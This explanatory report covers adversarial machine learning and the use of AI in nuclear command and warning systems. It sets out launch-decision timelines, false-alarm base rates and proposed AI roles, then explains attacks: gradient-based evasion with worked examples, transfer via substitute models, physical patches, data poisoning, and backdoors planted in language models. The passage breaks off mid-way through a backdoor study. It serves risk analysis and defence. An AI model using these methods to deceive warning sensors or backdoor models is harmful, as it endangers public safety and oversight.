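# Adversarial machine learning and AI in nuclear command systems

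## What are nuclear command systems, and what is adversarial machine learning?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and sends or withholds orders. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learned models, the kind of software behind most of today's artificial intelligence, and of defences against those attacks. The two subjects developed separately, but they overlap because armed forces want AI to help with warning and planning, and because any nuclear command system has opponents who would gain by deceiving it.

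Most public writing on NC3 describes the American system, which is large and has many old parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), most of them serve both conventional and nuclear operations. Russia's network is similar in size and age. China's is simpler and newer, and India and Pakistan run compact, centralised systems under collective political bodies.

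### The five functions

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) lists five functions that US nuclear command and control has to perform:

1. Detection, warning and attack characterisation. Someone has to notice a launch, pass the news on, and work out how many missiles are coming and where they will land.
2. Adaptive nuclear planning. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, keeps a library of prepared strike plans, and its planners can fit new options to a particular crisis.
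3. Decision-making conferencing. Secure lines connect the president with commanders and advisers, wherever they happen to be.
4. Receiving and executing presidential orders. Crews have to get the order, check that it is genuine and carry it out.
5. Management and direction of forces. Commanders need to know the state of their bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and to be able to move them.

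This list may change. Officials announced a review of US nuclear forces in March 2026, and it was still under way that September, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

A mistake in the first function affects the rest, because the planners, the president and the crews all rely on information from the warning centres.

### From a launch to an order

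The table follows Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), a minute-by-minute account of how the US command system would respond to Russian missiles. The account is a reconstruction by Blair, a specialist on US command and control, and has no official standing. In the table, NORAD is the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the US-Canadian organisation that watches for air and missile attack.

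| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume. The data go at once to warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon. |
| 4 | The NORAD and STRATCOM teams must report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high. |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach into a conference. |
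| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one. |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack. |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates. |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon war room which option to execute. Officers there check the president's identity against a code. |
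| 18 to 20 | The war room sends the launch order to submarines, missile crews and bombers. |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order; the land-based crews unlock and launch their missiles. |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos. |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States. |
| 35 to 40 | US submarines begin to fire. |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to think. This is consistent with a separate brief on launch authority, in which the Congressional Research Service reports that missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive and that some analysts think the president would have less than ten of those minutes. Missiles fired from submarines near the US coast might arrive in half the time. In such an attack, warheads would land before Blair's steps were complete, while the president was still deliberating.

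The order is a short encrypted text called an Emergency Action Message. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how it goes out over several radio and satellite paths at once, including very-low-frequency transmissions that reach submerged submarines. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, and no one can recall a missile after launch.

Experts disagree about how much time pressure constrains a president. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy lets a president "ride out" an attack and retaliate afterwards with the forces that survive. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, proposes that the president also be able to order a response that begins a few hours later, leaving time to cancel it if the warning proves false. Defenders of the present arrangements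 reply that a president and advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that the president can already choose between prompt and delayed responses. They may be right about most crises, but Winnefeld, who had watched many exercises, judged it highly likely that a president would be uncertain during the critical minutes.

### Always and never

The whole system must provide both positive control, which means that nuclear weapons can always be used exactly as ordered, and negative control, which means that nobody can ever use them without the president's explicit authorisation. An article in War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming the conflict between these requirements the "always/never" dilemma.

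"Always" and "never" conflict because most measures that serve one weaken the other. Electronic locks on US weapons, known as permissive action links, serve "never" by preventing a crew without the code from arming the weapon. But they weaken "always", because a crew cut off from headquarters by a first strike cannot arm it either. A government can solve the second problem by giving lower-level commanders the ability to launch on their own. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states which do this early in a crisis endanger the stability they hoped to protect. The need for speed creates the same conflict. Former CIA director Michael Hayden described the US process as "designed for speed and decisiveness", and every extra check reduces both.

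The codes, locks and two-person rule used for negative control can establish that an order came from the president, but not that the president had good reason to give it. If a false warning convinces the president to launch, the order is fully authorised and passes every check on its way to the silos. Protection against this failure has to come earlier, at the warning stage.

### Two errors and two kinds of sensor

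A warning system can make two kinds of error. A false positive reports something that is not there, such as a missile attack that nobody has launched. A false negative is a failure to detect a real event, such as a missile salvo that the system mistakes for a satellite launch or noise.

Neither error is a catastrophe by itself, because a person still has to decide how to respond. Winnefeld sets out four possible outcomes. If there is no attack and the president does not launch, the result is a close call. If there is an attack and the president responds, deterrence has failed but the command system has worked. The two disasters are a launch in response to an attack that never happened and a failure to respond to a real one. A false positive can lead to the first, and a false negative, or a true warning that nobody believes, can lead to the second.

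False positives are especially hard to keep down because real attacks are so rare. Some invented numbers show why. Say that a warning sensor delivers one verdict a day. It raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and it catches 99 real attacks out of 100. Say also that a real attack comes on one day in a million. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

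(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001), or about 1 per cent.

So 99 alarms in 100 would be false, although the sensor is very good by ordinary standards.

The remedy in US practice is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with, in the DoD's words, "two independent information sources using different physical principles". An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects the echo of its own radio pulse from a solid body. Sunlight on high cloud might look like a rocket plume to the satellite, but the radar would receive no missile echo. If the invented example had a second sensor with the same error rates and independent faults, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. When both sounded, the probability of a real attack would be about 99 per cent, up from 1 per cent with one sensor. The always/never dilemma remains, because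 requiring both sensors to agree raises the share of real attacks missed from one in 100 to two in 100.

Hays writes that US dual phenomenology dates from the Cold War and that the DoD issued guidance on it after false warnings in 1979 and 1980. One of its two weak points is timing. In Blair's schedule, the radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, after STRATCOM's commander has begun to brief the president, so the first part of the process relies on satellites alone. Hays thinks a signal from the current warning satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

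The multiplication above also assumes that the two errors are independent. A cloud reflection and a radar fault have no common cause, but an opponent can make two things go wrong at once. An opponent could also leave both sensors alone and attack whatever software combines their reports.

### Learned models and written rules

Warning systems have used computers since the 1950s, and for most of that time people wrote the rules. In an invented example, an engineer might specify that the computer raises an alert when a spot in the infrared image exceeds a certain brightness in three successive scans and moves as a rocket would. Other engineers can read the rule, see which condition set off an alert, and test what happens just above and just below the threshold. Such systems still fail, as they did in 1979 because of a training tape and in 1980 because of a computer chip.

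A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. Developers start with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters; large modern models have billions. They collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as infrared images marked "launch" or "no launch". A training procedure runs the examples through the function, measures the error in its answers, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. The procedure repeats this until the average error over the examples is small. Developers train large language models, which power chatbots, in much the same way, except that the examples are mostly text and the task is to predict what comes next.

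This works well where nobody can write down a good rule. Few people could specify in code what distinguishes a truck from a missile launcher in a blurred photograph, but a model can learn the difference from enough labelled pictures. However, the developers don't get a readable account of what the model responds to. Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the error. If most of the launchers in the training pictures stood on snow, the model may have learned partly to detect snow, and a test on similar pictures will not reveal it.

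A missile warning model would have to learn from test flights, space launches and simulations, because there has never been a large nuclear attack to record. Dumbacher calls producing high-quality training data for early warning a notable challenge.

### Why an accurate model can still fail

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on examples that they held back from training. If it gets 9,999 out of 10,000 right, they report an accuracy of 99.99 per cent. This average holds when inputs turn up about as often in use as they did in the test. That is roughly true, at least for a while, when inputs vary because of weather, wear and chance. But an opponent who finds the one input in 10,000 that the model gets wrong can present it every time.

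Email spam is a familiar example. A filter may catch nearly all of last month's spam, but that doesn't show how well it will catch new spam, because spammers reword their messages until they get through.

Researchers express the difference as two kinds of error rate. Here *f* is the model, *x* is an input, and *D* is the set of changes an attacker can make.

- Ordinary error is the share of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) is wrong.
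- Adversarial error is the share of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x* + *d*) is wrong for at least one change *d* in *D*.

If *D* includes the option of changing nothing, the adversarial error can never be smaller than the ordinary error, but it can be far larger. A model may have an ordinary error near zero and an adversarial error near 100 per cent. In that case, almost every input it handles correctly has an altered version that the attacker could produce and the model would get wrong. Testing on ordinary data measures the ordinary error and gives no upper bound on the adversarial error.

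Enemies can also fool systems that follow written rules, and decoys are much older than machine learning. But the defender who relies on a written rule knows what an enemy would have to imitate. The inputs that fool a learned model may be ones that no person would find suspicious, and the attacker may discover them before the defender does.

### Threat models

That second definition depends on *D*, which represents what the attacker can do. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which specifies the goal, knowledge and access of the attacker they are defending against.

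An attacker could want a missile warning system to make either kind of error. A state planning a surprise strike would want a false negative, or enough doubt to use up the few minutes the president has to decide. It is harder to see who would gain from a false positive, since the apparent attacker would suffer the retaliation. A third party that wanted two of its enemies at war might gain, and Winnefeld lists a malicious actor, perhaps using a cyber attack, among the possible sources of a false warning. A more modest goal would be to cause so many false alarms that the operators stop believing the system.

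Attackers differ in how much they know about the model they target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker knows nothing of its inner workings. Most real attackers would fall somewhere in between, with a fair idea of the sensor and the general type of model.

Access means what the attacker can alter, which might be the training data, the link between sensor and computer, or only the scene in front of the sensor. A foreign government presumably cannot log in to the US warning network. But it fires test missiles in view of US satellites, so it already determines part of what those satellites record and what a future model might learn from.

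Whether a model is safe depends on what the attacker knows about it and how many attempts they get. An attacker who can submit thousands of inputs and see each output can search for one that causes an error. If the model is secret and the attacker gets only one attempt, they have to guess or practise beforehand on a substitute model.

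## Where is AI used in nuclear command today, and where is it proposed?

Public accounts of where nuclear command systems use AI can seem to contradict each other, mostly because writers mean different things by AI. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, writes that these systems have contained AI since the Cold War, but she means software that follows written rules. An early example is the American SAGE air-defence network, whose computers processed radar data and helped to guide interceptors. By the 1970s, as Hays recounts, US infrared satellites came with software that recognised the signature of a missile plume.

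The use of learned models is newer and much less settled. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. There are trials, plans and many suggestions for using AI around those points.

| Function | What the software does or would do | Stage in US nuclear command, on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Separates missiles from clutter and merges reports from different sensors | Written rules in use; learned models in development |
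| Intelligence analysis | Searches images and reports for signs of change | In use for conventional operations; STRATCOM wants more of it |
| Planning | Drafts options and models their results | In development |
| Message routing | Picks the fastest and safest path for an order | Proposed |
| Network defence | Spots intrusions and odd traffic | Early use |
| Maintenance | Predicts which equipment will fail | In use on other military equipment; proposed for NC3 |

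### Sensors and warning

Learned models have come closest to nuclear warning in sensor processing. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered scenes, and that others are exploring AI that could tell a real threat from space debris or reflected sunlight. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a 2024 project in which the defence company Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. A track is a series of detections that a computer groups together as one moving object. The software uses the object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

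The most detailed public document is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The office wants software that merges live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and preferably two, even when it arrives in bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute. The office says existing tools struggle with closely spaced objects. Missile defence has long had this problem, because a long-range missile can release warheads, decoys and debris that travel through space close together, and a sensor may register them as a single object.

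The office also asks for confidence scores and a record of where each piece of data came from, which would help an operator question an alert. But it also wants the alerts to suit "automated workflows", in which one machine passes its output to the next without an analyst having to look first. The request is for a prototype, so it reveals little about what the Pentagon already has. Companies are preparing for this kind of work, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) mentions partnerships on AI for missile defence between Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian, and between BAE and Scale AI.

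### Planning, messages and maintenance

The officers who run US nuclear forces have mostly talked about less dramatic uses of AI. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) collects many of their remarks. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that his command was developing decision-support tools that use AI. A month later he explained that if a president gave him an objective, he would have to ask for a couple of hours to work out how to achieve it, and he would much rather ask for a couple of minutes. He also wanted help with intelligence products and with keeping track of his own forces. He ruled out anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

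In March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, proposed using AI to route messages. He expects a future network to offer many paths between the president and a missile crew, some of which an enemy will have compromised. In his view, a human operator couldn't tell which path was safest at a given moment, but software monitoring the whole network might.

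Analysts disagree about how much harm AI could do when choosing communication paths. Saltini suggests that a glitch might do little harm, at least compared with one in strategic decision-making. Hays puts this use in the middle of three risk levels, because software that reroutes traffic could cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation and so shift authority to whoever is still connected. His worry seems better founded, at least for the conference call before a decision. Once the president has given an order, a routing error would more likely delay it than change who is in charge.

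Maintenance is the least contentious use. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, who spoke on the same panel as Neuman, suggested that models trained on past faults could predict when a part is likely to fail, so that crews can replace it before it interrupts service. Other parts of the US armed forces already use AI for maintenance and logistics. Hays considers AI for maintenance low risk, along with simulators that imitate an adversary for training.

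### How far has it gone?

Cotton gave the Senate a fuller statement of intent in March 2025, which Hays quotes at length. He wrote that STRATCOM "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, and promised to keep a human in the loop. The command still needed data scientists who know AI and advanced computing platforms that work at several levels of classification. He also wrote that a gap still had to be bridged before AI could enter "the nuclear systems architecture".

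His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, took command in December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). Correll's language is more urgent. In a 2026 speech in Tampa, reported in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly across sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He wanted AI to flag signs of change long before an analyst could spot them, and to give leaders wargaming tools that quickly model a mission. But he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in fielding new technology, because programmes often fail to mature and agencies keep intelligence data to themselves.

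Neither commander named a learned model in use in nuclear command in any of these remarks. Secrecy could explain that, but two outside specialists gave a similar account. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their example of continuing nuclear work was cybersecurity for NC3.

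### The indirect route

AI could influence a nuclear decision even if a government kept every learned model out of NC3. The information that reaches a president comes from intelligence agencies and conventional forces as well as warning sensors, and those agencies and forces have adopted AI much faster than NC3 has.

In a hypothetical crisis, an image-recognition model labels forty trucks in satellite pictures as mobile missile launchers. An analyst with thousands of pictures to review accepts the labels and reports that the enemy is dispersing its missiles. The report goes into the president's morning briefing. That night an infrared satellite detects an ambiguous heat source, and the president, who now believes the enemy is preparing to fire, takes it for a launch. Although the warning system contains no AI, the president's interpretation of its data depends on the model's labels.

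Much of this chain already exists for conventional war. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance data. Scharre and Depp say that US forces used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Similar tools could supply reports about a nuclear-armed state.

AI can also enter nuclear command through conventional command networks. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is a Defense Department effort to link sensors, weapons and command posts across all the services and use AI to merge the data. Its Air Force component is the Advanced Battle Management System. Neither is a nuclear programme, and Hays notes that the Air Force system has no formal place in nuclear operations. But most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so a change made for a conventional purpose can alter the information nuclear commanders receive.

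The division of responsibility makes this harder to control. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the Senate Armed Services Committee points out that STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the warning and attack-assessment system, while US Space Command has taken over the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses the sensor data. Space Command might change the nuclear warning picture by adopting a better fusion tool for missile defence. Correll favoured adding "non-traditional" sensors to missile warning, which would bring in more data from outside the old, specialised network.

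AI may also matter before any missile is launched. "Left of launch" is the Pentagon's term for stopping an enemy's missiles before they fly, by sabotage, cyber attack or air strike, and it depends on predicting what the enemy will do. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a strongly critical article, discusses Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. In 2023 its software made about 32,000 predictions, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were right. That figure combines easy and hard predictions, so it doesn't show how often the software would be right about preparations for a nuclear attack. The company says its product calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it could have been taken for. If so, AI that influences nuclear decisions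 indirectly can also reduce danger.

### Russia, China, Britain and France

Evidence about the other nuclear powers is much thinner, and the fullest survey is still Saltini's from 2023. The European Leadership Network, the think tank where she worked, commissioned reviews of the Russian, Chinese, British and French literature and held workshops with experts. She then recorded whether official sources or outside experts had described AI as useful for each of five uses: early warning, surveillance, decision support, targeting and communications. An entry in her table shows interest and doesn't mean a state has installed anything. All five entries for Russia are based only on outside experts.

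The best-known piece of nuclear automation is Russia's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which Soviet engineers built so that a surprise attack on Moscow could not prevent retaliation. By the usual account, leaders switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions on home territory and it loses contact with the high command, authority to launch passes to a small duty crew in a bunker. The crew can fire rockets that broadcast launch orders in flight to the surviving missiles. Perimeter is semi-automatic because people still take the last step. Its logic, as described, is a short list of written conditions and doesn't need a learned model. Outsiders don't know how Russia has altered it since.

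Some Russian experts in Saltini's survey saw a possible role for AI in the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders. They also described existing uses, such as guarding sites and patrol routes and supporting day-to-day decisions. Russian planners worry especially about keeping their command system working after an attack. That concern may explain why ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

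Chinese official documents mention better early warning and AI for command decisions, but Saltini found none that directly addressed AI in nuclear weapon systems. Chinese analysts do see uses for AI in warning, surveillance and nuclear decision support, including predicting where an enemy will deploy its nuclear weapons. Some, however, think the technology is too immature to support nuclear decisions. Some Western governments suspect that China is moving towards launching on warning of an attack. If so, it will depend far more on fast and accurate sensors, which could increase its need for AI.

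France and Britain publish a good deal about military AI but very little about its nuclear uses. French official sources describe AI as useful for early warning and protecting communications. Saltini suggests that they avoid the nuclear question partly because they consider the technology immature and partly because France has a tradition of conservative debate about deterrence. British sources favour AI for planning and merging data, without linking it to nuclear weapons. Saltini thinks Britain could use AI to secure communications with its patrolling submarines, but she infers this from Britain's reliance on submarines.

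### The case for integration

Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that the people who decide whether to launch have too little help. They rarely want AI to make that decision itself.

Supporters of AI in nuclear command first point to the volume of data. Cotton spoke of terabytes that "would otherwise hit the floor" because nobody has time to examine them. Every new satellite adds more data, some of which may expose a false alarm. Software can compare all of it at once and doesn't get tired. However, in exercises that the European Leadership Network ran, many participants went back to traditional systems for both warning and data analysis.

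The case for using software to save time is stronger. Blair's schedule gives a president about seven minutes to deliberate. If software took two minutes off the steps before the briefing, the president would have nine, and the extra time might be enough to reach one more adviser. Saltini notes that the designers of Cold War automation also wanted to give officials longer to think. But software can't make the radar confirmation come earlier, because the missiles must first come into the radar's view. A faster first alert would help only if commanders gave the saved minutes to the president and didn't use them to act sooner.

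Better filtering could make alarms more believable. In the previous section's invented example, only about 1 per cent of a single sensor's alarms were real. If a learned filter removed nine in ten of the false alarms and never discarded a real one, that share would rise to about 9 per cent. This is a clear improvement, but far smaller than the one from adding a second, independent sensor, so a filter is a poor replacement for dual phenomenology. Its value also depends on never discarding a real warning.

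Agahi adds that AI could also monitor the sensors themselves. Software trained on normal readings might detect that a warning comes from faulty equipment. Technical failures have caused several false alarms in the past. But Agahi doubts that AI systems have the political and military context to judge what a genuine launch means. For example, a single missile launched from a test range means something different during a war than in a quiet month.

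Network defence may be the most persuasive part of the case. NC3 is moving from old analogue equipment to digital networks, which give attackers more ways in and which they can probe faster than human defenders can read the logs. Hays describes work at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on software agents that defend critical networks on their own. Errors are also easier to survive here than in attack warning. If the software mistakes ordinary traffic for an intrusion and shuts down one link, a launch order still has several other paths, whereas a false warning goes straight into the president's briefing.

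A competitive argument underlies these. Neuman told his audience that "if we don't think about AI, then we're going to lose." Saltini found the same fear of falling behind in all five states she studied. Competition is a good reason to run trials, but a rival's progress doesn't show that a particular model is reliable enough to install.

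## How do attacks on learned models work?

Researchers developed most attacks on learned models in civilian settings, working with photographs, email filters and chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups these attacks by whether they occur during training, when a model learns from examples, or deployment, when it processes new inputs. Within each stage, it classifies them by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The table follows this scheme but includes only the attacks that matter most here.

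| Attack | Stage | What the attacker has to control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Some of the training data | Errors in general, or on chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Some of the training data, and later an input that carries the trigger | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears |
| Evasion | Deployment | The input, or the scene in front of the sensor | A wrong output |
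| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries to the model | A copy to practise on |
| Prompt injection | Deployment | Text that a language model reads | The model follows the attacker's instructions |

### Evasion and the gradient

In an evasion attack, the attacker starts with an input that the model gets right and looks for a small change that makes the model get it wrong. By 2004 researchers had shown that this worked on simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently developed an efficient way to find such changes for neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition.

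In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced a very cheap version, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the same calculation as training, turned around. In training, the developer keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the error larger:

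x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

- *x* is the original input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and *x'* is the altered one.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- ∇*L* is the gradient. For each number in the input, it gives how fast the loss rises as that number increases.
- "sign" keeps only the direction, +1 or −1.
- ε is the most that the attacker may change any one number.

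So every pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever makes the answer worse.

A small invented model shows how large this effect can be. It classifies pictures of 100 by 100 pixels by whether they contain a truck. Its inputs are the 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and a total above zero means the picture is classified as a truck. The weights are a mix of positive and negative numbers, and their average size, ignoring sign, is 0.01. One picture of a truck scores +1.5, so the model classifies it correctly.

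The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about five of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Where the weight is positive they darken the pixel, and where it is negative they brighten it. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002 on average, but there are 10,000 of them:

0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.0

The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5, and the model no longer detects a truck. A person would see little or no difference between the two pictures.

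Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score because most of the pixel changes cancel out. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.02 at random and the weights were equal in size, the score would typically shift by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieved. A model that passes every test with a noisy sensor can therefore still be easy to fool.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear like this example, are vulnerable in the same way because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. In their tests on handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images, though people could still read them. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent, so confidence scores like those the Defense Innovation Unit requested for its threat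 display may not reveal such attacks. On ordinary photographs, a change no bigger than the smallest brightness step in the file was enough to alter a well-known network's answer.

Later methods are stronger. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Whenever the total change exceeds the limit, it brings the image back within that limit. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer, or compute a single "universal" pattern that causes the model to misclassify most images it is added to.

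All of these attacks need the gradient, which requires full knowledge of the model. An attacker without that knowledge can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods of this kind typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

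### Why attacks transfer between models

An outsider would not be able to query a secret military model. An attacker can instead train a substitute for the same task, use full knowledge of the substitute to develop an attack on it, and then use that attack on the real target. The attack often works on the target too, which researchers call transfer.

The truck example suggests that an attack built on a substitute model can work because the substitute only has to roughly match the target. Suppose the attacker has never seen the target's weights but has trained a substitute whose weights have the same sign for 90 per cent of the pixels. If all the weights are equal in size, 9,000 of the changes lower the target's score and 1,000 raise it. The net fall is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which is enough to bring +1.5 below zero. With 80 per cent agreement, the fall would be 1.2 and the attack would fail unless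 the attacker raised ε from 0.02 to a little over 0.025.

This fits *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), which says that the inputs that fool a model fill broad, continuous regions, and that the regions of two models can easily overlap. Researchers once thought these inputs were scattered in small pockets that an attack would have to hit exactly. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on patterns in the data that people don't perceive. Two models that learn from similar data would presumably pick up many of the same patterns, and an attacker who disturbs them would fool both models.

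Attacks usually succeed less often when transferred from one model to another. When Goodfellow and colleagues made altered digits using a second network, which they had trained to resist attack, the original network misread 40.9 per cent of them, less than half the error rate of a direct attack. Success also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the attacker's substitute model is. An attacker with no data resembling the target's training data will probably build a poor substitute, so keeping that data secret may protect a model as much as keeping its design secret.

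### Patches and other physical changes

An attacker who wants to change every pixel by a small amount has to access the image after the sensor records it and before the model processes it. Anyone with that access could usually do something simpler, such as replacing the image. An attacker outside the system can only change the scene, for instance by sticking a printed patch on an object.

A patch changes a small part of the image by a large amount, instead of changing many pixels slightly as the pixel attack does. In the truck example, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers 4 per cent of the picture. If the attacker can shift each of those 400 pixels by 0.5 in the most harmful direction, the score moves by 400 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.0, as before. An attacker who placed the patch over the largest weights would need fewer pixels. People can see a patch, but they may take it for dirt, a sticker or a marking,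 and they can't tell by looking at it how it will affect a model's output.

The attack is also harder in the physical world because the camera's distance and angle vary, the light changes, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Attackers often deal with this by optimising the patch over many simulated views, so that it raises the average loss across all of them. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Object detectors, which have to locate things as well as name them, are harder to fool because they examine many overlapping boxes at different scales. The same mathematics applies to radar and infrared images, but there the attacker has to change how an object reflects radio waves or gives off heat, and researchers have to test separately whether that works on military sensors.

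Attackers outside the laboratory seem to use gradients rarely. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Out of 4,600 pages about which the detector's image model was uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that someone had altered to evade it, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on US nuclear weapons, warn in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that many academic attacks ignore operating conditions and may fail in practice. They add that an attacker who has already broken into the computers will often find it easier to tamper with the AI directly. Gradient attacks are therefore good evidence that models have weak points, but weaker evidence of how a real opponent would look for them.

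### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training data. The crudest kind adds enough bad examples to make the model worse at everything, and developers can usually detect it because accuracy drops in ordinary tests. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answer only for a few inputs the attacker has chosen. An attacker who controls the labels can attach wrong ones. If someone else labels the data, the attacker has to alter the examples so that they still look correctly labelled, which usually takes more altered examples.

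The best-documented real cases involve models that keep learning while in use. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let their later messages through. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and the company withdrew it in less than a day because of what users had taught it. Attackers cannot retrain a model this way after its release if its parameters are fixed.

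A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. In a 2017 experiment that Smith and Ingram reproduce, researchers added a small yellow square to some training pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. The model learned to associate the square with speed limits, but it still recognised ordinary stop signs. Tests on ordinary pictures don't detect such a backdoor because none of them contains the square. Triggers can also be everyday objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings used in later experiments.

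An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without breaking into a developer's systems. Developers of large language models gather text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy addresses that have lapsed and put new content there. An attacker can also offer others a finished model to build on that already contains a backdoor. Ordinary malware spreads through shared models too. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site. These exploited a flaw in a common file format that lets a model file run code on the user's computer.

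### How many documents does a backdoor need?

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that share would be an enormous amount of text, so size seemed to offer some protection. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption together. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

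The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so larger models got more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times from different random starting points, for 72 models in all.

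Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of normal text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

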